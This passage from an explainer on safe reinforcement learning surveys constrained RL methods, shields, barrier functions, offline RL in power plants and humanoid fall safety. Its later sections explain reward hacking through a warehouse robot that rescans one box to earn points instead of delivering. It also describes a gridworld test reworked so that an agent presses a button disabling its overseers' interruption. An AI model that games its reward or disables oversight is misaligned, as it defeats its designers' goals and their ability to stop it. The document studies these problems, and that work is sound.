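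Their algorithm, Feasible Actor-Critic, requires the expected cost to stay within the limit from every feasible starting state. Each state therefore needs its own multiplier $\lambda(s)$, and because there are too many states to store these in a table, a second neural network learns to predict them. The size of a multiplier also shows where its state lies relative to the feasible region. It is zero where the limit makes no difference, is positive at the edge of the region, and grows without bound where no policy can meet the limit. Ma and colleagues treat anything above 2 as infinite, a threshold they chose by hand. In one of their simulations, moving blocks hem in a robot and the multiplier rises above the threshold. The robot turns and waits, the blocks move away, and the multiplier falls.

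The algorithm was tested on two Safety Gym tasks. An episode counted as dangerous if more than 10% of its actions were unsafe. TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian are standard Lagrangian methods.

| Task and measure | Feasible Actor-Critic | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Button: dangerous episodes in 100 | 3 | 73 | 52 | 66 |
| Point-Button: average share of unsafe actions | 6.4% | 13.2% | 10.5% | 11.1% |
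| Point-Button: reward | 17.1 | 25.7 | 18.8 | 20.5 |
| Car-Goal: dangerous episodes in 100 | 8 | 77 | 69 | 47 |
| Car-Goal: average share of unsafe actions | 6.1% | 16.7% | 12.3% | 9.8% |
| Car-Goal: reward | 7.5 | 18.6 | 12.5 | 11.0 |

Like the warehouse robot, PPO-Lagrangian meets the limit on average in the Car-Goal task, at 9.8%, but exceeds it in 47 of 100 test episodes. Feasible Actor-Critic avoids most of these violations but earns less reward on both tasks, which Ma and colleagues call a reasonable sacrifice. These figures date from 2021 and cover only two tasks, so they show the weakness of averages better than they show which algorithm is best today.

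Feasible Actor-Critic earned more reward than the other methods on three tasks where simulated robots walk under a speed limit. This was probably due to steadier training, since its stricter rule, which applies the limit from each starting state instead of on average, can't explain the gain. Ma and colleagues prove that when every starting state is feasible, any policy that meets the limit from each state also meets it on average, so the best policy under the average limit must earn at least as much. They also prove the reverse inequality under assumptions that they admit may be "a little strong", and where both results hold, the two optima are equal.

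Feasible Actor-Critic still averages over what may happen after the start, though it no longer averages over starting states. If the warehouse robot drives fast on every shift that begins at the north dock and slowly on all others, the algorithm rejects the policy. If every shift starts in the same place and the robot drives fast at random one time in three, the expected cost from that place is 2, and the algorithm accepts the policy.

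### The worst moment

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, removed the averaging over time. They replaced the total cost with the worst moment of a run. A function $h(s)$ is zero or negative when a state respects the safety rule and positive when it breaks it. The safety value of a state under a policy is the highest $h$ that will ever occur from there on:

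$$V_h^{\pi}(s)=\max_{t}\,h(s_t),\qquad s_0=s$$

If the safety value is at most zero, the rule holds forever. For the braking car, let $h$ be the number of metres the car is past the obstacle's position, so $h=-30$ when the car is 30 metres short of it. If the car starts braking 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, the best policy stops it 10 metres short, and the safety value is $-10$. If it starts 30 metres away at the same speed, it has not yet broken the rule, but even the best policy would stop it 10 metres too late, so the safety value is $+10$.

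The idea comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, a branch of control theory. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a tutorial, explains that this analysis works out the set of states from which a system can end up in a given target set. For safety, the target is everything that breaks the rule. An exact answer requires the solution of a partial differential equation, which is often out of reach for a realistic machine. Yu and colleagues therefore let a neural network learn the safety value from experience, with the help of a simple relation:

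$$V_h^{\pi}(s)=\max\{h(s),\,V_h^{\pi}(s')\}$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. The worst moment from now on is either the present one or the worst moment from $s'$ on, so the network can learn from single steps rather than complete runs.

Earlier researchers had combined reachability with RL, but according to Yu and colleagues, the resulting agents learned only to be as safe as possible, so a car trained that way might never leave the garage. Yu and colleagues instead maximise reward inside the feasible set. Outside it, where a violation is certain, they ignore reward and minimise the violation. They do this with a separate multiplier for every state, as in Feasible Actor-Critic.

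In one test, a simulated drone had to follow a circle that extended beyond the permitted altitudes of 0.5 to 1.5 metres. The new method followed the circle closely where the limits allowed and, once trained, never broke them. Two ordinary methods followed the circle better but broke the limits. A version with a hand-designed barrier function stayed within the limits but only flew back and forth horizontally, because it treated almost any vertical movement as dangerous.

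Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their agent is safe only after training. Early in training, it even breaks the safety constraint more often, because it explores up to the edge of the feasible set. Their proof assumes a machine with finitely many states that responds to each action in exactly one way, and it guarantees only a locally optimal policy.

### Newer work on feasibility

Yang and colleagues' Feasible Policy Iteration, from 2023, drops the multiplier. It repeatedly estimates the current policy's reward, works out from which states that policy is safe, and improves the policy. From safe states, the policy is updated to increase reward without leaving the safe region, and from other states only to reduce danger. Yang and colleagues prove that the safe region never shrinks from one round to the next, which a Lagrangian method can't guarantee. The proof again assumes finitely many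 states and exact calculation, but the practical version uses neural networks.

In Yang and colleagues' comparison on the four control tasks, the practical version broke no limits. One Lagrangian method did as well on three tasks but failed in 8.9% of episodes with the drone. Another failed in every drone episode. On robot navigation tasks from Safety Gym, which involve far more sensor readings, Yang and colleagues claim only near-zero violations.

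The group has since turned to machines that must stay safe while they learn. A robot can collect data only where it knows it is safe, but it needs data to find out where that is. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) addresses this problem by starting with a rough model that lists every state an action might lead to. An action is allowed only if all the listed states are safe and leave the robot with another allowed action. As the robot collects data, the lists get shorter and more actions are allowed. The process stops when the lists can't be shortened further and no more actions can be added.

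Their results are recent and much smaller in scale. The method is judged by how much of the largest possible safe zone it finds, and it broke no limits while exploring. On a task where a point moves along a line, with 1,271 possible states, it found the whole safe zone after 8 rounds. On a pendulum with 441 states, it found about 52% after 14 rounds. The method also depends on a constant that measures how sharply the machine's response can differ between similar situations. The true value on the first task was 1.73. With an estimate of 1.90, the method still found the whole zone, but with 2.00 it found about 1%. An estimate below the true value would undermine the safety guarantee, so an engineer has to guess slightly high.

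Other researchers have taken up the 2022 formulation. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, names the search for the largest feasible set as the main challenge in solving it. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) describes reachability analysis as one of the most widely used approaches to limits that must hold at every step. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) combines the formulation with diffusion policies, which produce actions much as image generators produce pictures. In offline RL, *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses the same definition of a feasible state, but warns that training can become unstable when a policy and its safety values learn at the same time. The oscillating multiplier was an early case of this instability, which the newer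 definition of safety has not eliminated.

### Where researchers test these methods

Most of these comparisons need a common set of tasks, and for several years that was Safety Gym. It has three simulated robots: a point, a car and a four-legged machine called Doggo. The tasks are to reach a goal, press a button or push a box, each at two levels of difficulty. Some obstacles are solid pillars, and others are circles on the floor that a robot can drive through but that incur a cost. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the point and car robots received 76 numbers from their sensors at each step and Doggo received 112. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) counts Safety Gym among the most popular public benchmarks for safe RL and lists successors, including one with more robots and another with classical control tasks.

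*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is intended as a unified benchmark. All ten authors work at Peking University, and one also belongs to the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The benchmark includes single-robot and multi-robot tasks, and lets a policy learn from camera images. OmniSafe, from the same group, implements many algorithms on a common code base, so that comparisons depend less on who programmed each one. Xie's survey used it to compare four algorithms. Members of the group also applied the constrained approach to language models in Safe RLHF and to instruction-following robots in SafeVLA.

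Algorithms are easier to compare on a shared benchmark, but their results aren't equivalent if they were tested under different safety limits. An algorithm passes Ma and colleagues' version of a Safety Gym task if it keeps unsafe actions below 10% on average, but the same algorithm would fail if the rule had to hold at every step. The strongest guarantees come from the smallest problems. Yang and colleagues' 2026 method checks its model against every combination of state and action, and its computing time grows with the cube of the number of combinations, so it can't be run in that form on a robot with 76 sensor readings.

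### Who writes the cost function?

All of these methods take the cost function and the limit as given. Gu and colleagues warn that a loose cost function may fail to keep the agent safe, while a limit of zero or below may ruin its performance. Yu and colleagues write that a proper threshold "relies on engineering intuitions" and differs from task to task. Their method needs no budget for total cost, but someone still has to write $h$. This is easy for the drone's altitude limits of 0.5 and 1.5 metres, but much harder for an instruction such as "do not get in the packers' way".

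Gu and colleagues list five definitions of safety at the start of their review. Under one, an agent is safe if it acts, reasons and generalises in line with human desires, which is close to what Western researchers mean by alignment. The review then models safe RL as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which includes human desires only to the extent that someone has expressed them as rewards, costs and limits.

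Stating a safety problem as a constraint can change the problem, as the Tsinghua group's use of *AI Safety Gridworlds* shows. The original tests keep the designers' wishes out of the reward. For Feasible Policy Iteration, Yang and colleagues borrowed four of the tests and stated those wishes as constraints. For example, the agent may not push the box into a corner. In a boat race that rewards passing checkpoints, it may not go back and forth over the same checkpoint, which is a version of the warehouse robot's belt trick. The algorithm quickly learned to obey the constraints in all four tests.

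In one case, the conversion reversed the original test's aim. That test measures whether an agent will accept interruption by its overseers, and the agent fails if it presses a button that disables the interruption. In Yang and colleagues' version, the agent should press the button before heading for the goal. They describe their changes to the tests as slight, which is fair for their purpose. They wanted to know whether an algorithm obeys a constraint, and it would have obeyed the opposite constraint just as well.

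## How is a machine kept safe while it is still learning?

An algorithm that obeys a constraint by the end of training may have broken it thousands of times along the way. Those violations are harmless in a simulator, but on a real robot they can cause damage. Safety during training is separate from safety in use, and many methods provide only one of them. Lagrangian methods often don't provide safety during training, and offline RL usually doesn't provide it in use.

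A machine can avoid a danger from its first step only if engineers give it some knowledge of that danger in advance. A method that Zhu Fei and colleagues published in 2019 shows how hard it is to keep a machine safe without that knowledge. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the method sorts states into safe, critical and dangerous ones and keeps two stores of experience. Safe experience trains the main network. Critical and dangerous states that led to failure train an extra network, whose output becomes a penalty in the main network's objective. In tests on six Atari video games, the agent entered dangerous states less often, but Zhu's group reported wide fluctuations and unstable training. The store of failures also starts empty, and the agent can fill it only by failing, which does no harm in a video game. Wang and colleagues place the method in a class that they mark as safe during training,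 although it reduces failures without eliminating them.

Later methods differ mainly in what the engineers must have before training starts.

| Mechanism | What engineers need beforehand | Protection during training | Protection in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | A model that predicts danger, and a backup controller | Yes, where the model is right | Yes, if the shield stays on |
| Barrier function | Equations of motion, the limits of brakes or motors, and a formula for the safe states | Yes, where the equations are right | Yes, if the filter stays on |
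| Human interruption | A person who recognises danger in time | Mostly | Depends on what the machine learned from the person |
| Offline RL | Records of past operation | Yes, because the machine does not act | None, unless engineers add a constraint |

### Shields

A shield is a program between the policy and the motors. Wang and colleagues credit the idea to Alshiekh and colleagues, who wanted to keep an agent safe both while it learns and afterwards. In the usual form, every decision goes through four steps:

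1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The shield uses a model of the machine to predict the state that would follow.
3. It checks whether a backup controller could still keep the machine safe from that state.
4. If so, the machine carries out the proposed action. If not, the backup controller takes over.

In another form, the shield works out the safe actions first and offers the policy only those.

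Suppose the warehouse robot drives at 2 metres per second, selects an action every half second, and needs 1 metre to stop. It is 2.5 metres from a rack, and its untrained policy selects driving straight on. Half a second later the robot would be 1.5 metres away and could still stop, so the shield allows the action. The policy then selects the same action, which would leave the robot half a metre from the rack, too close to stop, so the shield brakes.

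For the shield to work, the engineers had to know the robot's stopping distance and the position of the rack. The shield's model doesn't include a packer who steps out from behind the rack. Like Amodei and colleagues with their robot helicopter, Wang and colleagues doubt that engineers can supply enough knowledge to cover every danger in a complex task. They also point out that a shield may detect danger in a state from which no backup controller can recover.

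A shield also complicates learning. If the shield stops the robot, but the robot records that it chose to drive on and came to rest safely, it will learn that driving at racks is harmless. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Safety Mechanism for Industrial Process Control* (2026), Liu, Huang and colleagues address this by storing both the action the policy proposed and the corrected action the plant carried out. The plant is a distillation column that purifies ethylene glycol, a chemical used in antifreeze and polyester. Five cooperating agents each control one quantity: the steam that heats the column, the liquid returned at the top, the product drawn from the bottom, the product drawn from the side, and the temperature of the side product after cooling. The safety mechanism corrects their actions according to the liquid level at the bottom of the column and the purity of the product.

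After 40 days of training in simulation, output was 5.72% higher than under manual operation and average net profit was 49.26% higher. Purity always stayed within its limit. Profit may have risen so much more than output because the policy also saved steam, or because margins were thin to begin with. Liquid level and purity were both treated as safety limits, but a wrong liquid level can upset the column, while low purity mainly spoils the product. The whole experiment ran in simulation, so it shows that the mechanism works when the model of the column is correct, but a real column also has fouled pipes and faulty sensors.

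A wheeled robot or a chemical plant usually has an obvious backup, such as braking or returning to a known setting, but a four-legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) includes a severe test of a learned backup on a simulated Unitree Go2, a robot dog with 12 controls. A second network, trained as an opponent, pushed the robot's torso with up to 50 newtons from any direction. A run failed if any monitored corner of the torso came within 10 centimetres of the ground. The robot stayed safe in 16% of runs without a filter and in 38% with a filter that intervened only at the last moment. The paper attributes the failures with the filter to errors in the neural networks, which late intervention makes worse. A shield with a perfect model would have no such errors, but engineers have to learn the model of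 a machine this complicated from data.

### Barrier functions

A control barrier function measures how much room for error is left, so that a filter can intervene gradually. Engineers choose a function $h$ of the state $x$ that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. (This is the opposite of the sign that Yu and colleagues use in their reachability method.) The filter then allows only actions $u$ that satisfy

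$$\dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha\,h(x)$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the engineers choose. The margin may shrink, but the maximum rate allowed falls as the margin gets smaller. A machine that starts with a positive margin and always obeys the inequality therefore never crosses the boundary.

Take again the car that can brake by at most 5 metres per second every second, and so needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop from speed $v$. If the obstacle is $p$ metres away, a sensible margin is the distance left over after an emergency stop, $h=p-v^2/10$. With acceleration $a$, this margin changes at the rate $-v-va/5$. Putting that into the inequality and solving for $a$ gives

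$$a\le-5+\frac{5\alpha h}{v}$$

At 20 metres per second and with $\alpha=0.5$, the rule gives these limits:

| Distance to obstacle | Margin $h$ | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | +2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 m | −3.75 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s², full braking |
| 30 m | −10 m | −6.25 m/s², more than the brakes can deliver |

If the learning policy outputs an acceleration at 50 metres, the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted action, which is braking at 3.75. At 100 metres, the policy can try a fairly wide range of actions.

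The calculation depends on the assumed braking strength. On a wet road the brakes might slow the car by only 4 metres per second every second, so the true stopping distance would be 50 metres. A car 40 metres from the obstacle would still be just safe according to the formula, but it would hit the obstacle at about 9 metres per second even with the brakes fully on. Assuming a longer stopping distance would prevent this crash but make the car slower on dry roads. Cheng and colleagues estimate the uncertainty from data with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range along with each prediction. Wang and colleagues, who review this work, object that the method still assumes the engineers have a valid set of safe states, which is hard to obtain.

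Some researchers use a barrier function only after training. *UEREBot* (2026), which teaches a four-legged robot to dodge fast-moving obstacles, uses one to filter commands while the robot is operating. Without the filter, the robot can avoid a moving object and collide with something stationary nearby. The filter has to find a command that satisfies a static barrier, a dynamic barrier and the limits of the motors. In a tight enough corner, no such command exists, and the inequality does not indicate which collision would be less harmful.

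A related tool from control theory, the Lyapunov function, assigns each state a value, similar to energy, that must fall over time. Just as a ball in a bowl loses energy until it rests at the bottom, a machine whose controller has a suitable Lyapunov function returns to a chosen state. Berkenkamp and colleagues used this to let an agent explore only where a known controller could still bring it back. Lyapunov methods give a stronger property than barrier functions, which keep the machine inside a region but need not return it to any particular state. However, Wang and colleagues note that Lyapunov functions are usually difficult to construct. Berkenkamp's version also requires that the machine's response not change too abruptly between similar states, a condition that an ordinary neural network may violate.

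### A person who interrupts

Engineers may recognise a danger when they see it even if they can't write it down. Saunders and colleagues had a person watch an agent and block any dangerous action before it happened. A program recorded each situation, the proposed action and whether the person intervened. The researchers then trained a network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. It took over from the person once it performed well on records kept out of its training.

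This method needs no equations of motion, but someone must see trouble early enough to stop it. Wang and colleagues conclude that it may require long hours of supervision, handles only fairly simple accidents, and can't rule them out. Even a Blocker that catches 99% of dangerous actions lets 20 through if the robot attempts 2,000 during training. The robot may also improve enough to reach parts of the warehouse that it never visited under supervision, where the Blocker has no human decisions to imitate. Prakash and colleagues tried to shorten the supervision with a model that predicts danger, but they tested their system only on a four-by-four grid and another small simulated world.

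A person can also supervise the machine throughout training. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) reports such an experiment with a real car. During the first 10,000 steps, the car behaved almost at random and the human took over often. The takeover rate then fell, but it rose again around 50,000 steps, when the researchers introduced pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. By 60,000 steps the rate was falling again, and by 80,000 the car completed the route without help.

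Takeovers are a reasonable measure here because the person's job is to prevent the collisions that researchers would otherwise count. But the second peak shows that the low takeover rate before 50,000 steps reflected the traffic the car had already met and gave little indication of how it would react to a cyclist. The unaided drive at the end has the same limitation.

Human guidance can also teach bad habits. Wang and colleagues describe HACO, a driving method that reduced the need for human intervention but produced an agent that drove slowly and gave way too often at junctions. *ROVE* (2026), which studies humanoid robots that handle objects, finds that people who take control just before a failure often make hesitant, inefficient or wrong corrections, and that a robot that treats these as expert demonstrations can copy the errors. Its method still relies on a person to keep the trial safe,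 but it trains a second network on experience of mixed quality to estimate how good each situation is, so that the robot learns more from the useful parts.

### Learning from recordings

In offline RL, an algorithm uses records of past states, actions and results to look for a policy that would have done better. In principle, engineers don't need a model of the machine or a description of the danger.

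Offline learning can go wrong when the algorithm evaluates actions that are not in the recorded data. Suppose the warehouse robot's records show only careful driving past people, at up to 1 metre per second. A network trained on them might estimate that driving at 3 metres per second triples the deliveries without increasing the number of close calls. A robot learning online would correct this mistake after one attempt, but an offline algorithm cannot test its estimates. Because it looks for the action with the highest estimate, it tends to select actions whose value it has overestimated. Most offline algorithms therefore keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour or lower their estimates for unfamiliar actions. These methods discourage actions that are unusual in the data, whether or not those actions are harmful.

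*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes the system for coal-fired power stations that Wang and colleagues included in their survey. The researchers came from Tsinghua University, Xidian University and the technology company JD, where they did the work. They had one to two years of records from each generating unit, in some cases from more than 800 sensors. After they merged related sensors and controls, their policy took about 100 to 170 numbers as input and adjusted 30 to 50 settings, mainly valves and baffles. The reward was weighted 80% towards combustion efficiency and 20% towards lower emissions of nitrogen oxides. Costs covered violations of limits on load, internal pressure and temperature, with weights set by experts. The team formulated this as a constrained Markov decision process and used a Lagrange multiplier to enforce the limit on costs.

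One or two years of data was too little to find a much better policy, so Zhan and colleagues also trained a simulator on the records. They did not trust it completely and checked each of its predictions in two ways. First, they added small random disturbances to the input. If the predicted outcome changed a lot, they discarded it. Then they estimated how common such a combination of state and action was in the records. If its estimated density $p$ fell below a threshold $l$, they reduced the reward $r$:

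$$\hat r=\frac{r}{1+\kappa\,(l-p)}\qquad\text{if }p<l$$

With $\kappa=5$, the value used in the benchmark tests, a shortfall of 0.2 halves the reward and a shortfall of 1 cuts it to a sixth. The policy can still go beyond what operators have done before, but it gets less reward for doing so. In those tests, a tolerant threshold worked better when the simulator was accurate, and a stricter, more cautious one worked better when it wasn't.

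DeepThermal only recommends settings to a human operator, who decides what to change. A screen in the control room shows the current value of each setting beside the recommended one, in red or yellow if the two differ substantially. The team installed the system at four large plants and published results for two of them, in Nanning and Langfang. Most tests lasted an hour to an hour and a half and compared efficiency before and after the operator followed the recommendations. The largest improvement in each of the six tests was between 0.31 and 0.65 percentage points. In the best test, at Langfang in July 2020, efficiency rose from 93.34% to 93.99% in about an hour. Nitrogen oxides also fell in that test, from about 128 to 119 milligrams per cubic metre, but stayed roughly level in most of the others.

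Zhan and colleagues estimate that a gain of half a percentage point saves a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. But the tests were short, and no comparison unit ran without the system at the same time. The reported improvement is also the peak, which will usually be higher than the average.

There is less evidence on safety than on efficiency. Zhan and colleagues write that all four power plants operated safely, but they give no count of violations or near misses. They tested the safety constraint numerically on a simulated running robot, using three different limits on the total force in its joints, and the policy stayed below the limit each time. At the plants, an experienced operator could ignore bad advice from the policy, so safe operation there doesn't show that the policy would have been safe on its own.

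The records also contain few examples of what happens near a boiler's limits, because good operators keep well away from them. The simulator is therefore least reliable where a mistake would be most serious. The penalty on unfamiliar actions helps by steering the policy away from these regions, even if the specific dangers there haven't been identified. It can't help if a worn valve makes a familiar action dangerous, so Zhan and colleagues left out very old data and designed the system to be retrained every few months. In their survey, Wang and colleagues found only one offline algorithm with an explicit safety constraint. Three members of Zhan's team developed that algorithm, which lowers the estimated value of unsafe actions during training.

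### Why so many examples come from industry

Industrial plants suit this kind of research better than streets or homes do. They already store years of sensor data, and their engineers have written down limits on pressure and temperature, so much of the cost function exists before the research begins. Operators are on duty anyway and can try out advice without handing over control. Zhan and colleagues count more than 2,000 coal-fired plants in China, which generated over 60% of the country's electricity when they wrote, so a small improvement could also spread widely.

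A power station can't let an untrained policy experiment with its boiler, and Zhan and colleagues considered an accurate simulator impossible to build because extreme heat and pressure keep sensors out of parts of the system. Offline RL, which trains a policy on existing records, was one of the few options left. *A Review and Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Decision-making* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes RL as promising for process industries such as oil refining because it can work without a model of the process. The obstacles it lists are very large numbers of states and actions, complicated constraints, and operating conditions that keep changing. Changing conditions are a particular problem for policies trained on old records.

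State funding probably plays a part. The National Key Research and Development Program supported both DeepThermal and the review by Huang and colleagues at the East China University of Science and Technology. But Western companies have taken a similar approach where the economics are similar. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) describes live trials in which DeepMind and Google, working with the building-systems company Trane, cut energy use at two sites by about 9% and 13%. The team also had to learn from offline data and satisfy constraints.

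Researchers have since applied several of the same safety methods to cooling. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) cites one study of data-centre cooling that uses a Lyapunov function and another, led by DeepThermal's first author, that uses offline RL. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that offline RL saved 14% to 21% of the energy in a working data centre. It also notes that Google's earlier report of a 40% cut in cooling energy, based on a neural network's recommendations, drew criticism because outsiders could not reproduce it. Industrial trials in both China and the West are hard to reproduce because a company usually owns the plant and its data.

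### Robots that will fall anyway

Humanoid robots have few of these advantages. They have no long operating history, and a humanoid that loses its balance can't always recover. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) states that no existing approach fully prevents falls. Its policy tries to keep the robot from falling, softens the landing if it falls anyway, and then gets it back on its feet. The researchers tested the policy on a real Unitree G1. This humanoid is made in Hangzhou, but laboratories in many countries use it, so its use doesn't show that a study is Chinese.

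Two projects move the dangerous part of learning into simulation, where a robot can fall repeatedly without damage. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets a simulated humanoid find its own way of falling with less damage, then transfers the result to a real one. *SafeFall* (2025) combines a network that predicts a fall with a policy that controls the landing. On a real G1 robot, the network and the policy both run 50 times a second. In a sideways fall, the robot turns so that its rigid torso takes the impact and the cameras in its head face upwards. In a forward fall, it stretches out its arms. Training took 280 hours of GPU time and put no real robot at risk. However, a simulated floor only approximates a real one, and a landing that protects the robot's head could injure a person standing beside it.

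Researchers also need a fair way to compare methods that allow some falls. A plain count of falls favours a robot that hardly moves. *SafeExplorer* (2026), which lets a recovery controller intervene while a simulated robot learns, instead counts the falls that occur before the robot reaches a set level of reward and stays there. For the Go1, another four-legged Unitree robot, that level is 4,500 points. The average number of falls covers only the training runs that reach the level, so *SafeExplorer* also reports how many did. Otherwise, a method that failed to reach the level in nine runs out of ten could look safe because the average would include only the tenth.

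## What happens when the reward itself is wrong?

Shields, barrier functions and cost limits keep a machine from doing damage while it earns its reward, but they don't check whether the reward is right. Suppose the warehouse robot carries a barcode scanner, and its engineers give it one point per scan because every delivery begins with a scan. In an hour it can scan and deliver 5 boxes, or it can stand at a shelf and scan the same box 60 times. Standing at the shelf earns more points and stays within the cost limit of one collision per hour.

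| Policy | Reward (scans) | Cost (collisions) | Boxes delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Rescan | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Both policies stay within the limit, so a constrained optimiser selects rescanning, which has the higher reward, and no boxes arrive. A Lagrangian method also selects rescanning. Neither policy causes a collision, so rescanning scores 55 points more for any value of $\lambda$.

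A stricter limit on close calls can even favour the wrong policy. The robot has to drive past people to deliver boxes, but it can rescan without moving. If delivering causes an average of 0.2 close calls an hour and the company sets a limit of 0.1, the robot can spend at most half its time on deliveries, while the limit doesn't restrict rescanning at all.

The engineers could add a constraint on what the reward leaves out, such as a minimum of 4 deliveries an hour. The robot would then deliver 4 boxes in 48 minutes, rescan for the remaining 12 minutes, and earn 16 points. That is an improvement, but engineers who can count deliveries could reward them directly.

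### Why almost any imperfect reward is hackable

Skalse and colleagues define the problem with two inequalities. Let $J_1$ be the expected return under the proxy reward and $J_2$ the expected return under the true one. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

In the warehouse, switching from delivering ($\pi$) to rescanning ($\pi'$) raises the score from 5 to 60 and lowers deliveries from 5 to 0.

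The main theorem, that nearly every imperfect reward is hackable, covers a machine that may use any policy. Some restricted sets of policies do allow useful unhackable pairs, but a safety limit usually leaves a faulty reward hackable among the policies it permits. This is because the theorem also holds for any set that contains an open set, which roughly means that the machine can change all the action probabilities of some policy slightly and still be in the set. A cost limit leaves such a set whenever some policy meets it with room to spare, because a small enough change won't use up that room. Skalse and colleagues show that, for the same reason, it doesn't help to consider only policies close to the best proxy score, or only nearly deterministic ones.

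They use a cleaning robot to show how little an engineer can safely leave out of a reward. The robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and its owner values each clean room at 1 point. If the reward covers the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, a higher-scoring choice of rooms is never worse for the owner. If it covers only the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. In this example, leaving things out is harmless only if together they matter no more than the least important thing in the reward. A warehouse reward that counts deliveries but leaves out people, glassware and ladders would not meet this condition.

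Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is strict, perhaps too strict, because it makes a reward hackable even if no learning algorithm would ever find the harmful policy. They cite experiments by Alexander Pan and colleagues, who built deliberately imperfect rewards and found hacking in 5 of 9 settings. Hacking can also begin suddenly. The proxy and true rewards may rise together for most of training, until the machine learns a new behaviour and the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising. Engineers would see nothing wrong if they tested the warehouse robot in its first week, when more scans still mean more deliveries.

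Skalse and colleagues list constrained RL as a possible alternative to maximising a reward. That seems right when the constraints cover most of what the designers care about. But in the Chinese control papers, the constraints usually cover only the dangers, and the reward defines the task.

### Rewards as an engineering problem

For robotics and control researchers, the more immediate problem is often that the machine can't learn from its reward. A reward is sparse if the machine rarely receives it. A robot that gets a point only for completing a delivery may make thousands of random movements without earning a point, which leaves it no way to tell promising movements from useless ones.

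One remedy is reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards for progress. Suppose the engineers give the robot a point for every metre it moves towards the conveyor belt. The robot can then drive one metre forwards and one metre back all day and collect a point each time it goes forwards, so the remedy has created a new way to cheat. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues published a form of shaping that avoids this. It gives each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$ and adds the change in potential to the reward:

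$$r'=r+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. If the potential is minus the distance to the belt, then, ignoring discounting, the robot gains a point for each metre it moves towards the belt and loses one for each metre it moves away, so driving in a loop earns nothing. Ng and colleagues proved that this kind of shaping doesn't change which policy is best. But if the original reward counts scans, the best policy with shaping is still to rescan.

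The other common remedy is inverse RL, which learns the reward from an expert's behaviour. Song and Li, of the Beijing University of Chemical Technology, and Xu, of the National University of Defense Technology, reviewed this work in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning Algorithms, Theory and Applications* (*Acta Automatica Sinica*, 2024). They explain that researchers proposed inverse RL because reward functions are hard to design by hand.

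Inverse RL could catch the scanning mistake. Suppose the engineers record a skilled worker who scans and delivers 5 boxes in an hour. If only scans counted, the worker would have done better to scan one box 60 times, so a reward for scans can't explain the worker's behavior. An algorithm that assumes the worker acted well will look for a reward under which delivering boxes is the better choice. But the algorithm has to consider rescanning as an alternative, and nothing in the recording suggests it.

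The same recording can also fit several rewards. The worker might want boxes on the belt or just want the shelves empty, and a robot that learned the second reward could throw the boxes on the floor. Song and colleagues list this kind of ambiguity as the challenge for one family of algorithms. For other families, they list heavy computation, the choice of prior assumptions, poor adaptation to complex and changing environments, overfitting, instability, and demonstrations that are too few or unbalanced.

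These are mostly problems of recovering a reward from data. The list doesn't include policies that exploit errors in a learned reward, and none of the first 81 works in the survey's bibliography has reward hacking in its title. Two of them combine inverse RL with constraints, and one of those is about recovering the constraints from demonstrations. Titles are a crude measure, though, and overfitting is closely related to reward hacking. A reward that fits the demonstrations too closely may give wrong scores to behaviour the expert never showed, and a policy trained to maximise the score may learn that behaviour.

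The two fields also use learned rewards differently. Many control engineers treat a learned reward as the solution to the design problem and then optimise it. Skalse and colleagues conclude that such rewards are "almost certainly hackable". They recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting, then testing that policy before deploying it.

In newer work on robots that follow instructions, researchers are still looking for rewards that are easier to learn from. These robots use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several systems that give frequent rewards instead of a single reward for success. For example, RFTF uses a model that estimates how promising a situation is, while SRPO measures progress with a world model, which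 predicts what will happen next. Engineers then don't have to write a shaping formula, but each estimate is another proxy and may be wrong about movements that weren't in the model's training data.

### A robot that learned to push

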